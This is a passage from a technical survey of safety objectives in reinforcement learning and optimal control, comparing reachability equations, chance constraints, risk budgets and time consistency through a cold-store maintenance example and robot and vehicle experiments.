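In Fisac and colleagues' equation, γ has to be below 1 for stable learning and close to 1 for accurate values. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate parameter for each purpose. To update a state's value, the method draws a random number of steps n, with a mean of 1/(1 − λ), and finds the worst margin over those n steps of a recorded run. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current estimate of the value at the end of those steps.

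Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that the values approach the true worst margin as λ approaches 1. By their formula, each update shrinks the gap between two sets of estimates to at most

(1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ)

times its previous size. With λ and δ both at 0.99, their main setting, the factor is about one half, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. Ruin on day 100 would then have a value of −7.3 on day 0, where the one-step equation gives −3.66. Raising λ to 0.999 and leaving δ alone would bring the value to −9.6 and reduce the factor to 0.09. The price is that the agent needs long recorded runs.

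The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They pushed the robot or sent obstacles at it while it walked under an existing policy, and used the learned value to predict whether it would lose its balance or be hit. The baseline was the one-step equation with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. In the table, warning time is a share of the longest possible warning, and a missed state is one the method rated safe even though a violation followed.

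| Test | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, one-step | Missed states, λ-Reachability | Missed states, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulated, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulated, moving obstacles | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Real robot, pushes | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

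The one-step method probably did badly because each update passes information about a violation back only one step. Setting λ to 0, which also limits the method to one step, gave almost equally poor results in simulation. On the real robot, a shorter look-ahead (λ = 0.5) worked slightly better against pushes, giving 84% of the possible warning time. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict, and recommend matching the look-ahead to the usual time to failure.

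The two parameters are not fully separate in practice. On simulated flat ground, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of missed states from 0.2% to 17.5%. The experiments also assume a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe. That is reasonable after a push, but if a recording of a worn compressor ended before the breakdown, the agent would learn that the compressor is safe.

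### When outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, a designer has to decide whether to take the expected value before or after the minimum. Suppose one plan puts the store ten degrees out of range on one of the next ten days, each equally likely, and another puts it two degrees out on all ten. The expected reward on any given day is −1 under the first plan and −2 under the second, so the minimum of the expected values favours the first. But the first plan always has one day at −10. The expected minimum is therefore −10 for the first plan and −2 for the second, which favours the second.

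Researchers have confused these two objectives. Tang and colleagues report a case in which a run is scored by its best reward rather than its worst. Quah and Quek (2006) set out to maximise the expected value of the best discounted reward, but their method swapped the expectation and the maximum, so it maximised the best of the expected rewards instead. Gottipati and colleagues pointed out the error in 2020.

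Tang and colleagues consider both objectives valid for different purposes. An owner of a hundred cold stores that share reserve cooling capacity might care about the worst day for the whole fleet. The minimum of the expected values approximates this if the stores fail independently. An owner with one store full of vaccines needs the expected minimum.

The obvious recursion for a random system computes neither. It replaces the value of the next state with its expected value:

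V(s) = min(m(s), E[V(s′)]).

The recursion's result is never below the expected minimum and never above the minimum of the expected values. Suppose the overhaul puts the store three degrees out of range and has a 20% chance of destroying the unit, which would leave the store ten degrees out. The expected minimum is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−3) = −4.4. The recursion takes the lower of the reward during the overhaul, −3, and the expected value afterwards, −2. The result is −3, the same as for an overhaul with no risk.

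An agent can get the expected minimum right by learning the whole probability distribution of the worst margin, as Tang and colleagues suggest, or by adding the worst margin so far to the state. Past margins can change which action is best. For example, a manager has to choose between a certain day at four degrees out of range and a gamble with a 30% chance of ten degrees and a 70% chance of none. If the store has never been out of range, the gamble has the better expected minimum, −3 against −4. If the store has already been three degrees out, the certain day is better, −4 against −5.1.

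The expected minimum can't distinguish careful from careless maintenance when failure is inevitable. The compressor has a daily failure chance of 1% under careless maintenance and 0.01% under careful maintenance, but it scores −10 either way because it eventually fails. With the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues at γ = 0.99, the scores are about −5.0 and −0.1, which gives the manager a reason to maintain the compressor carefully. Discounting favors delaying a failure whether or not the failure can be avoided.

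### A floor with a sum above it

A designer can also set a floor on the minimum and use a sum or an average to choose among the plans that stay above it. If the cold store must never be more than four degrees out of range, the floor rules out ruin, and "Overhaul now" has the best long-run average of the remaining plans. If the limit is two degrees, only "Run worn" remains. The floor must therefore be low enough to allow any repair the owner would want.

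*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* builds such a combination into a single equation. Leaving out the random outcomes and the adversary, the joint value Q of an action is

Q = (1 − γ) · min(r, m) + γ · min(r + Q′, S).

Here r is the reward, m is the margin, Q′ is the joint value of the best next action, and S is the action's safety value from the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. The researchers explain the result with an imaginary inspector who can stop the run at any step and replace all later rewards with the safety value. The inspector chooses the worst time for the agent, so a policy with a negative safety value gains nothing from large rewards later.

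The cap S brings in a number of its own for the designer to choose. If the margins are small compared with the rewards, the cap also cuts into the value of safe policies. The researchers therefore multiply every margin by a factor K, and they prove that the agent learns the best safe policy if, among other conditions,

K ≥ (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)d),

where R is the highest reward per step and d is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has in the kernel. With R = 1 and d = 0.1 degrees, K has to be at least 1,010 at γ = 0.99 and about 200,000 at γ = 0.99995. The researchers warn that a very large K can make the calculations unstable, and they tuned it by trial and error. A smaller K makes the agent keep its distance from the limit. At γ = 0.99 and K = 1,000, the agent loses at most what it would cost to stay a tenth of a degree inside the range.

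The safety value is less reliable when outcomes are random, because it places the expectation inside the minimum. Good margins in the likely outcomes can then outweigh a rare failure. If the margin is 3 today and the next value is 5 with a probability of 90% and −10 otherwise, the expected next value is 3.5, so the undiscounted recursion gives 3, which looks safe. The safety theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every action that might leave the kernel has a clearly negative safety value.

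In 11 simulated environments with an adversary that pushed the robot towards failure, the joint method averaged at most 0.03 violations per run. In six of those environments, it earned more reward than any of the four comparison methods. The most relevant comparison is with a safety filter, which learns how to stay safe separately and overrides the agent's actions near the limit. The filter also had almost no violations in most environments, but the joint method earned more reward in ten of the 11. On a one-legged hopping robot, for example, the joint method earned 3,267 and the filter 1,170. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so they do not guarantee the safety of the neural networks in these tests.

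Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, combine the floor with a goal instead of a sum. Their agent maximises the smaller of two numbers, the best reward it ever gets and the worst margin it ever has:

min(maxₜ rₜ, minₜ mₜ).

If a positive reward marks the goal and a positive margin marks safety, the score is positive only if the agent reaches the goal and stays safe both before and after. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated F-16 has to enter a block of airspace without crashing afterwards. The equivalent for a cold store would be completing an overhaul at some point without ever letting the store go below the floor.

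An agent with this objective needs memory even when nothing is random. Sharpless and colleagues describe a robot that would rather not drive over a traffic cone but will do so to reach its target. Whether it should cross the cone depends on whether it has already reached the target, which can't be determined from its current position. They therefore add the best reward and the worst margin so far to the state, and prove that the agent needs no other information about the past.

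They also show how to split the problem into two steps. The agent first learns how well it can stay safe from each state, ignoring the goal. It then learns to reach the goal, but reaching it counts only to the extent that the agent can stay safe from there. With little tuning, the algorithm was safer, faster and more successful than methods that adjust a penalty during training. The drawback for maintenance is that the agent only has to reach the goal once. After it completes one overhaul, it gets no further credit for the condition of the store, provided the store stays above the floor.

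### The charge of over-caution

Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make an agent "excessively conservative". Their definition of safety combines two worst cases that a designer could adopt separately: the worst moment of the run and the worst disturbance an adversary could choose within set bounds.

The cold-store manager refuses the overhaul because the run is scored by its worst moment. Scoring the run by its average, while requiring the state never to fall below a set floor, fixes this without allowing ruin.

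Planning for the worst disturbance causes a different problem. Suppose a long power cut would put the store 12 degrees out of range whatever the state of the cooling unit. If the manager has to assume that such a power cut will happen, every plan scores −12, so an assumption meant to make the manager careful removes the incentive to maintain the unit. The manager could leave power cuts out of the model, but then the score wouldn't account for them.

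Experiments give mixed evidence on how much caution reduces performance. In a simulated world with wind, Tang and colleagues found that agents maximising the minimum reward behaved more conservatively and consistently than those maximising other combinations of rewards. Sharpless and colleagues start from the observation that hard constraints often reduce performance. But the joint method outperformed the safety filter against the same adversary, which suggests that some of the loss comes from learning safety separately from the task.

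Ganai and colleagues consider random disturbances a more reasonable assumption than adversarial ones, because the agent then doesn't always have to expect the worst. Few methods so far handle random disturbances. Of the 14 main works in their survey, five consider only adversarial disturbances and five consider none.

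## Chance constraints: limiting the probability of violation

Requiring the state to stay above a floor at every moment is useful only if some plan is certain to do so. When a power cut or sudden breakdown can happen under every plan, the owner has to decide how much risk to accept. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the state falls below the floor. It rules out plans that are too risky but does not rank the rest, so designers usually pair it with a cost to minimise, such as the electricity bill.

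### Four requirements that sound alike

"At most a 1% chance of violation" can mean several things, depending on which steps it covers. Let Vₜ be the event that a violation occurs at step t.

- A *stagewise chance constraint* limits each step separately: P(Vₜ) ≤ δ for every t.
- A *joint chance constraint* over a finite run limits the probability of at least one violation in the first T steps to ε.
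- A joint chance constraint over an infinite run limits the probability of at least one violation, ever, to ε.
- A limit on expected violations caps either the discounted sum P(V₀) + γP(V₁) + γ²P(V₂) + … or the long-run average of P(Vₜ). This is a constraint of the kind found in a constrained Markov decision process.

Engineers often apply the stagewise form only to the next step, given the latest measurement, as Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) note in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*.

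The requirements can diverge widely. For example, suppose two cold stores each have a 0.1% chance of being out of range on any given day. In store A, violations are independent from day to day. Store B has a 0.1% chance of having received a faulty unit, which would put it out of range every day. Otherwise, it is never out of range. Both stores meet a stagewise limit of 0.1% and have 3.65 expected violations in ten years, but the chance of a decade without a violation is 2.6% for store A and 99.9% for store B.

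An owner whose vaccines spoil at the first lapse should choose store B. One who can tolerate a few scattered warm days, but not ten years of them, may prefer store A. A limit on expected violations can't express either preference. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, argue that limits on expected cost may fail to control rare but very costly runs. They instead limit the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. If the budget is 20 lapses per decade, without discounting, store A has less than one chance in a billion of exceeding it, and store B has one in a thousand.

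Nothing is random in the three maintenance plans, so each day's violation probability is either 0 or 1. The plans still fare differently.

| Requirement | Run worn | Overhaul now | Run to ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagewise, at most 5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Joint over 100 days, at most 5% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Joint over an infinite run, at most 5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Average, at most 5% of days | Fails (10%) | Passes (0%) | Fails (100%) |
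| Discounted, at most 1 day at γ = 0.95 | Fails (1.57) | Fails (4.52) | Passes (0.12) |

A scheduled overhaul is certain to violate the condition, so neither a stagewise constraint nor a joint constraint covering those days allows it. An owner who wants to permit the overhaul has to exempt planned repairs or limit expected violations instead. A joint constraint over a finite run also allows deferral past its last step, which is how "Run to ruin" passes the 100-day test.

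What happens after the last step may not matter if the equipment has a known retirement date. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) notes that many maintenance problems call for a limit on the probability of failure over a system's operating life.

### Small daily risks over a long run

If each step has an independent probability p of a violation, the chance of T steps without one is (1 − p)ᵀ. A daily risk of 0.1% therefore gives a 69% chance of a year without a violation and a 2.6% chance of a decade without one. For a 95% chance of a decade without a violation, the store's daily risk must be at most about 0.0014%, or one in 71,000.

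When the risks are not independent, a designer can use *Boole's inequality*. Let N be the number of violations in a run. If there is at least one violation, N is at least 1, and if there is none, N is 0. The expected value of N is therefore at least as large as the probability of any violation:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[N] = P(V₀) + P(V₁) + … + P(Vₜ₋₁),

where t is the length of the run. A designer can split a joint allowance among the steps and be sure of staying within it. Splitting 5% evenly over 3,650 days gives 0.00137% a day, hardly stricter than the 0.00141% that independent lapses would allow.

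The inequality is far too strict when violations come in clusters. For store B, the sum over a decade is 3.65, which is above 1 and so gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation, although the true probability is 0.1%. To certify store B at 5% using the inequality, the owner would need the chance of a faulty unit to be below 0.0014%, when a 5% chance would be enough. Absorbing failures have the same effect because one breakdown makes every later day a violation.

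*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this strictness raises a policy's cost. It compared an exact method with an earlier one by Ono and colleagues, which uses Boole's inequality, on a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost locations were forbidden. When the required probability of avoiding those locations for the whole run was 60%, the exact method's policy had a cost of 4,122 and the earlier method's had a cost of 5,822. At a required probability of 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. The gap shrinks as the required probability approaches 100%, provided that complete safety is achievable.

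The sum can also rank plans in the wrong order. In their three-step example, one plan has a 10% chance of failing at the first step and staying failed, while another has a 20% chance of failing at the last step. The sums are 0.3 and 0.2, so a method that penalises the sum selects the riskier plan if the costs are otherwise equal. A later failure adds fewer failed steps to the sum, so the method favours plans that fail later even without a discount factor.

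### Runs that never end

Suppose that a run without a violation so far always has a probability of at least p of a violation at the next step, where p is some fixed positive number. The chance of getting through the first step is then at most 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is at most (1 − p)², and the chance of getting through n is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This goes to zero as n grows, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. However small p is, no policy can meet a joint constraint over an infinite horizon with any ε below 1. According to Schmid and colleagues, this is one reason stagewise constraints are popular for endless tasks.

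The risk in this proof is the chance of a violation in a run that has had none so far. On each day, Store B has a 0.1% chance of being out of range, yet it has a 99.9% chance of never having a violation, because one day in range proves that its unit works.

An infinite joint constraint may be achievable if the daily risk of a first violation keeps falling. If pₜ is the probability of a violation on day t given none before, and is always below 1, the chance of never having a violation is the product of the factors 1 − pₜ. This product is positive exactly when the sum of the pₜ is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 1% on day 1 and falls in proportion to 1/t², the chance of staying in range forever is 98.4%. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, a violation is certain eventually, although the chance of having none in the first decade is still about 92%.

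Cordiano and colleagues turn the infinite constraint into a form that standard planning methods can handle. They add a flag to the state that stays at 1 until the first violation and is 0 afterwards. A second variable equals 1 only at the step when the flag drops. A run can have only one first violation, so the probabilities add up exactly:

P(any violation) = P(first violation at step 0) + P(first violation at step 1) + …

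Boole's inequality overestimates the probability of at least one violation because it counts repeated violations. Counting only the first violation removes this error and makes the constraint additive, like an expected total cost. The planner adds a penalty λ for a first violation to the running cost and adjusts λ by the Lagrangian method. Because the method discounts running costs but not the risk of violation, the best action can depend on the time, so the agent has to keep track of the weight γᵗ.

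The same equation shows when the constraint is feasible. Engineers often assume that disturbances must have a maximum size. Cordiano and colleagues show that this isn't necessary if the probability of a first violation fades fast enough. Their example is a system whose expected squared deviation from its target is at most cρᵗx₀² at step t, where x₀ is the initial deviation and ρ is below 1. If a deviation of L is a violation, the total risk is at most

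cx₀² / (L²(1 − ρ)).

Suppose c = 1, ρ = 0.9, the limit is three degrees and the system starts 0.2 degrees off target. The probability of ever exceeding the limit is then at most 4.4%, which satisfies a 5% chance constraint over an infinite horizon.

The policy has to keep the probabilities of a first violation on each day t to a total of at most ε. It isn't enough for them to shrink exponentially as t grows. Under a constant daily risk of 0.1%, they do shrink exponentially, because fewer and fewer runs are still without a violation, but they add up to 1.

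Systems can meet this condition if the disturbances shrink as the system settles or die out over time. Neither is typical of maintenance, since a heat wave in year ten is as severe as one in year one, and the cooling unit is older by then. For a cold store, the more plausible way to get a guarantee over an infinite horizon is still to have a cooling unit strong enough for the largest possible disturbance and to repair it so that it stays that strong.

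Even then, the guarantee depends heavily on the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the error at one step does not generally extend to an infinite run. If the model gives a daily risk of zero and the true risk is one in a million, the error over a decade is about 0.4 percentage points. Over an infinite run, a violation is certain, but the model's estimate of its probability is still zero.

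Cordiano and colleagues also state that their procedure converges to a policy that is optimal, meets the constraint and never randomises. However, their proof assumes that the violation probability converges when λ does, which may not happen. In the two-action example of Massiani and colleagues, λ would approach the value at which both actions are equally good, but the policy would keep switching between them.

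*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports similar switching in a simulation where a robot could take a short route through a picking zone and risk a contact, or take a longer route around it. Lowering the risk limit from 30% to 2% reduced the mean contact rate from 26.8% to 1.1% and raised the cost from 22.4 to 34.0. The mean rate stayed within the limit, but individual instances could exceed it at intermediate limits. At limits of 20% and 10%, mixing routes gave an expected cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single policy without randomisation.

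### Discounting the probability of violation

Another way to make an endless constraint achievable is to give distant violations less weight. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, require that

P(V₀) + γP(V₁) + γ²P(V₂) + … ≤ e.

The left side can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), even if the disturbances have no maximum size.

Their controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. With a fixed limit, a large disturbance could leave it with no acceptable plan. To prevent this, the controller takes the rest of the previous plan, adjusts it for the latest disturbance and calculates an upper bound on its discounted violations. That bound becomes the new limit, so at least one acceptable plan always exists. The limit can rise after a bad disturbance, but Yan and colleagues prove that its expected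 growth is slow enough for the original constraint to hold when measured from step 0. They bound each violation probability with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the disturbances.

The constraint allows permanent violation if it starts late enough, because violation at every step from k onwards adds only γᵏ/(1 − γ) to the discounted sum. Yan and colleagues use γ = 0.9 and a limit of e = 3.5 in their numerical example, which allows permanent violation from step 10 onwards because it contributes only 3.49. With a limit of one discounted violation, a cold store could fail permanently on day 59 at γ = 0.95, or on day 459 at γ = 0.99. The discounted budget of Lu and Yi has the same weakness, because even certain ruin on day 100 uses only 1.18 discounted degree-days at γ = 0.95.

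Yan and colleagues' controller did not use this freedom. It minimises a cost that penalises deviations from the target without discounting, and they prove a bound on that cost's long-run average. In 1,000 simulated runs, the discounted number of violations averaged 0.83, far below the limit of 3.5, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose upper bound on the probability of violation.

But here the cost function, rather than the constraint, protects the distant future. With a suitable feedback rule, the controller's behaviour converges to what would be optimal without the constraint. In *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2020) state that the discount factor determines how much priority immediate violations get over distant ones, and that this priority keeps the problem feasible. If a cold-store manager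 minimised only the electricity bill, neither the cost function nor the constraint would prevent a sufficiently late failure.

### How an agent spends its risk allowance

A joint constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole run, but lets the agent choose when to take the risk. A manager allowed a 5% risk over a decade could take most of it in the first month or save it for the last year. A stagewise constraint prevents this by limiting the risk at each step, but lets the total risk build up over time.

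An agent that plans over a rolling window can far exceed a joint risk allowance even if each plan stays within its proportional share. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) considers an agent that plans N steps ahead and has a total allowance of α for T steps, so each plan's share is αN/T. The agent can use the whole share on the first step of a plan, carry out that step, and receive a new share when it plans again. Over T steps, the risks it takes can add up to αN, which is N times the intended total.

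For example, a manager who allows a 5% chance of violation over a decade and plans 30 days ahead would allow each plan about 0.041%. If the manager made a new plan every day and each plan put all of its risk on its first day, the daily risk would be 0.041%. The chance of a violation within the decade would then be 78%, even though every plan met its limit. This assumes that each day's risk applies to a store that is still in range.

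Huang and colleagues fix this with a running account. It starts at ρ₀, grows by δ at each step and shrinks by the risk of each action taken. This keeps the probability of a violation by step T below

ρ₀ + δT.

The agent can act only if its risk budget also covers an emergency plan for reaching safety. The method was designed for vehicles, which can brake to a stop, and a collision does not count as a violation if the controlled vehicle is standing still. In simulated driving, the method was both safer and less conservative than strong alternatives. It has also been run on an 18-wheel-class lorry.

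A cold store has no equivalent of an emergency stop, because switching off the unit warms the store. The manager would need a spare unit or somewhere else to put the stock. The account allows saved risk to accumulate. To allow 5% over a decade, δ has to be 0.00137% a day. A manager who took no risks for a year could then take a 0.5% risk on a single day. After 200 years the bound reaches 100%, so it gives no guarantee for an endless run.

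### Failing on purpose

An agent may also use its allowed probability of failure to reduce its expected cost by failing deliberately. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision between two actions. The first costs nothing and always fails, while the second costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The agent must succeed with a probability of at least 25%. Always choosing the second action would give a 50% chance of success at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost policy chooses each action half the time, accepting certain failure whenever it chooses the first, and so succeeds with a probability of exactly 25% at an expected cost of 0.5.

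A cold-store manager could do the same. Suppose normal operation is certain to keep the store in range all year, and the owner asks for a 95% chance of a year without violations. A manager who minimises the expected electricity bill could draw a random number on January 1 and, with 5% probability, leave the cooling unit off all year. This satisfies the constraint exactly and cuts the expected bill by 5%. The manager introduces this risk only because the constraint allows it, since normal operation would have avoided any violation.

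Schmid and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2023 when they simulated a fishery, a maintenance problem. The manager had to catch as much as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more with a probability of 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovered. With the exact method, the manager fished harder early on and caught 130.1 units on average. With a penalty for every step in violation, as in the method of Ono and colleagues, the manager put off a crash until near the end and then caused one deliberately, catching 121.7 units.

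In the 2026 study, a delivery robot had to reach a target safely within 15 steps with at least 60% probability, using as little actuation as possible. Under the usual policy, it sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. Schmid and colleagues changed the objective to count only the actuation cost of safe runs. The robot then took shorter, riskier routes and failed only when one of them went wrong. Across 1,000 simulations, the average cost of a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

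They repeated the comparison on four maps, again aiming for a 60% success rate. The table gives average costs.

| Map | Successful runs, usual | Successful runs, revised | Failed runs, usual | Failed runs, revised | All runs, usual | All runs, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
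| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The difference is clearest in the failed runs, which had costs below 1 under the usual objective because the robot barely moved, and between 4 and 7 under the revised one because it was trying to reach the target. The cost of successful runs fell on every map, though only slightly on the simplest. The average cost over all runs rose on every map, so the usual objective is better for an owner who bears the cost of every run and doesn't mind the failures.

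The revised objective also lets the robot lower the cost of successful runs by accepting more risk. On a map with a narrow shortcut, that cost fell from 17.0 when 96% of runs succeeded to 12.4 when 46% did. Under the usual objective, accepting more risk left the cost of successful runs unchanged and only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed at the start.

If only failed runs were left out of the cost calculation, an agent facing an unusually high-cost but safe run could make it fail so that its cost no longer counted. Schmid and colleagues therefore also leave out safe runs above a certain cost, and they don't count those runs towards the required success rate. The agent then gains nothing by making them fail, but it also has no reason to keep their costs down. In the one-step example, deliberate failure is still optimal, tied with always trying, so picking the safest of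 the tied policies requires a second optimisation.

The method also covers only runs of a fixed length and requires the agent to track its accumulated cost. Solving the problem on a grid of positions and costs took 80 to 110 seconds for each setting of the safety reward, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A reinforcement learning version avoids the grid, but it took between 91 and 132 minutes, and its successful routes had higher costs on three of the four maps.

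The remedy also assumes that losses from a failed run don't matter, as a drone's battery charge doesn't matter after it crashes. But the owner of a ruined cold store still has to pay for the spoiled stock. Including that loss in the objective would remove much of the incentive to fail on purpose, although a fixed penalty can't reliably keep the risk at a chosen level.

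## What each rule asks of the agent after a violation

Suppose the cold store was three degrees out of range all day yesterday, its deepest lapse so far. The manager can bring it back into range today, leave it three degrees out for another 30 days before restoring it, or never restore it. The table shows each plan's score under each rule, assuming nothing else goes wrong. The discounted sum uses γ = 0.99 and counts from today.

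| Rule | Restore at once | Restore after 30 days | Never restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0 | −78.1 | −300 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Minimum, counted from the start | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Minimum, counted from today | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Joint constraint, counted from the start | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Joint constraint, counted from today | Kept | Broken | Broken |

Only the discounted sum separates all three plans. It favours speed even when restoring the store is expensive. If the restoration has a one-off cost of C, in the same units as one degree out of range for one day, then restoring after n days has a total discounted cost of

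300 + γⁿ(C − 300).

The manager should restore the store today if C is below 300, and should never restore it if C is above 300. If C stays the same from day to day, waiting a month is never the best plan.

A delay of any finite length doesn't change the long-run average, so every morning the plan to restore the store in 30 days ties for best. A manager who always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never restores the store and ends up with an average of −3. Using bias as a tie-breaker prevents this, because the 30-day delay lowers the bias by 90.

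When a rule leaves plans tied, the manager chooses between them on other grounds, such as the electricity bill. A minimum counted from the start still stops the manager from letting the store go more than three degrees out of range, but a joint constraint counted from the start no longer restrains the manager. A stagewise constraint on tomorrow's violation, given today's temperature, stays in force whatever happened yesterday.

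### When a breach removes the reason to comply

Schmid and colleagues worked out the optimal policy under a joint constraint in 2023. The policy uses a flag that drops from 1 to 0 at the first violation, as in Cordiano and colleagues' method. While the flag is 1, the policy balances the running cost against the chance of a violation. Once it is 0, the policy minimises cost alone, in the same way however strict the constraint was.

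In one simulation, a vehicle moved at constant speed under random disturbances, with a cost that grew with its distance from a target. Two policies each kept the vehicle out of a forbidden area in 90% of runs. One was derived from a single penalty of 12,645 for the first violation, the other from a penalty of 8,205 for every step in the area. A vehicle that strayed into the area left as fast as it could under the per-step penalty, but continued through it under the single penalty. The average cost over 150 runs was 7,260 with the single penalty, compared with 7,580 with the per-step penalty.

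Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They think the joint constraint suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and in which the constraint no longer matters once the agent has broken it. A vaccine store fits this description if a lapse in cooling has spoiled its only batch, because further cooling would waste electricity, but not if it expects new stock next week.

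A learning algorithm can also remove the incentive to recover when the objective does not. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up the amounts by which each step exceeds a safety limit, so that good steps can't offset bad ones. The cold store's state reward works the same way. Their agent estimates which states are unsafe and which leave it no action that is certain to avoid unsafe states. In both kinds of state, it ignores safety and maximises reward, on the grounds that no action can completely avoid danger. Everywhere else, it chooses only among safe actions. A manager using this algorithm would therefore decide what to do with a warm store based on the electricity bill, even if a day's cooling would bring it back into range.

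Xiong and colleagues prove that the total violation during learning grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time in violation. This guarantee is useful when the agent can learn to avoid violations, but less useful when the machine will sometimes fail however well the agent runs it.

### Deciding once and deciding again

An agent can keep the objective it had on day 0 or set a new one each day based on the current state. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a series of decision problems *time consistent* if the strategy chosen at the start is still optimal each time the agent solves the problem again. Hyperbolic discounting that always measures delays from the current day is not time consistent, even if nothing is random.

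Expected sums of costs pass this test as long as the strategy chooses actions based on the current state instead of following a fixed schedule. A schedule of repairs every March goes out of date after an unexpectedly hot summer, whereas a rule to repair the unit when wear reaches a certain level already covers that case.

Under the minimum, if nothing is random, the best plan counted from today is also among the best counted from the start, but the reverse may not hold. For example, after a lapse yesterday, waiting a month to restore the store is optimal for the original objective because the lapse has already fixed the score, but it is a poor plan counted from today.

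In *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018) found the same problem when the worst case is over possible scenarios instead of time steps. In their example, the agent must buy one or two units of something, at a price of 1 in one scenario and 4 in the other. Buying one unit in either scenario has a worst-case cost of 4. So does buying two units when they are cheap and one when they are expensive. Both plans are optimal at the start, but if the cheap scenario occurs, the second plan costs 2 and the first costs only 1. The worst case lacks *strict monotonicity*, meaning that an improvement in one scenario need not improve the score. If only one plan is optimal at the start, this problem can't arise.

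When outcomes are random, the two versions of the minimum can rank the same options differently. In the earlier choice between a certain day at four degrees out of range and a gamble on ten degrees or none, the gamble is better if the minimum is taken from today onward, but the certain day is better if it is taken from the start, which includes yesterday's three degrees.

Joint constraints can be inconsistent even before a violation. Suppose half of all summers are hot and the manager may take a 5% risk of violation over the season. Saving electricity is most worthwhile in hot summers, so the best plan is to accept a 10% risk in a hot summer and none in a cool one. A manager who applies the 5% limit afresh once the summer arrives has to abandon the plan if it is hot, and has a 5% allowance that the plan left unused if it is cool.

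Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, explain why the usual step-by-step calculation fails here. They replace the constraint with a penalty that depends on the probability of staying safe. The calculation works if the penalty for an average probability equals the average of the penalties, which is true of linear penalties and perhaps of no others. The penalty for breaking a hard limit isn't linear. In the example, the average risk of 5% has no penalty, while the 10% risk in a hot summer has an infinite one. A fixed penalty per percentage point of risk would avoid the conflict, but it can't reliably hold the risk at a chosen level.

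Carpentier and colleagues show that the agent can restore consistency by basing its decisions on the probability distribution of the state as well as the state itself. They acknowledge that this is intractable in practice, because a distribution over a continuous range of states is infinite-dimensional. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) describes a less demanding method, which lets the constraint level vary between the later problems and adds extra state and control variables. In the summer example, the extra variable could be the remaining risk allowance, which the manager would set to 10% on entering a hot summer and to zero on entering a cool one.

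### Adding the past to the state

The safety flag and the remaining risk allowance are both examples of state augmentation. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for it, which turns almost any way of scoring a finite run into an ordinary sum. The designer chooses a record h that holds whatever the score needs to know about past rewards, and adds it to the state. At each step, the agent receives an adapted reward equal to the change in the score:

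(score of the run up to now) − (score of the run up to the previous step).

These changes add up to the final score, so any standard learning algorithm can maximise it. For the minimum, the record h is the worst reward so far. The first reward counts in full. After that, the adapted reward for a new state reward r is min(0, r − h), and the record becomes min(h, r). Here is the calculation for six days in the cold store.

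| Day | State reward | Worst before that day | Adapted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
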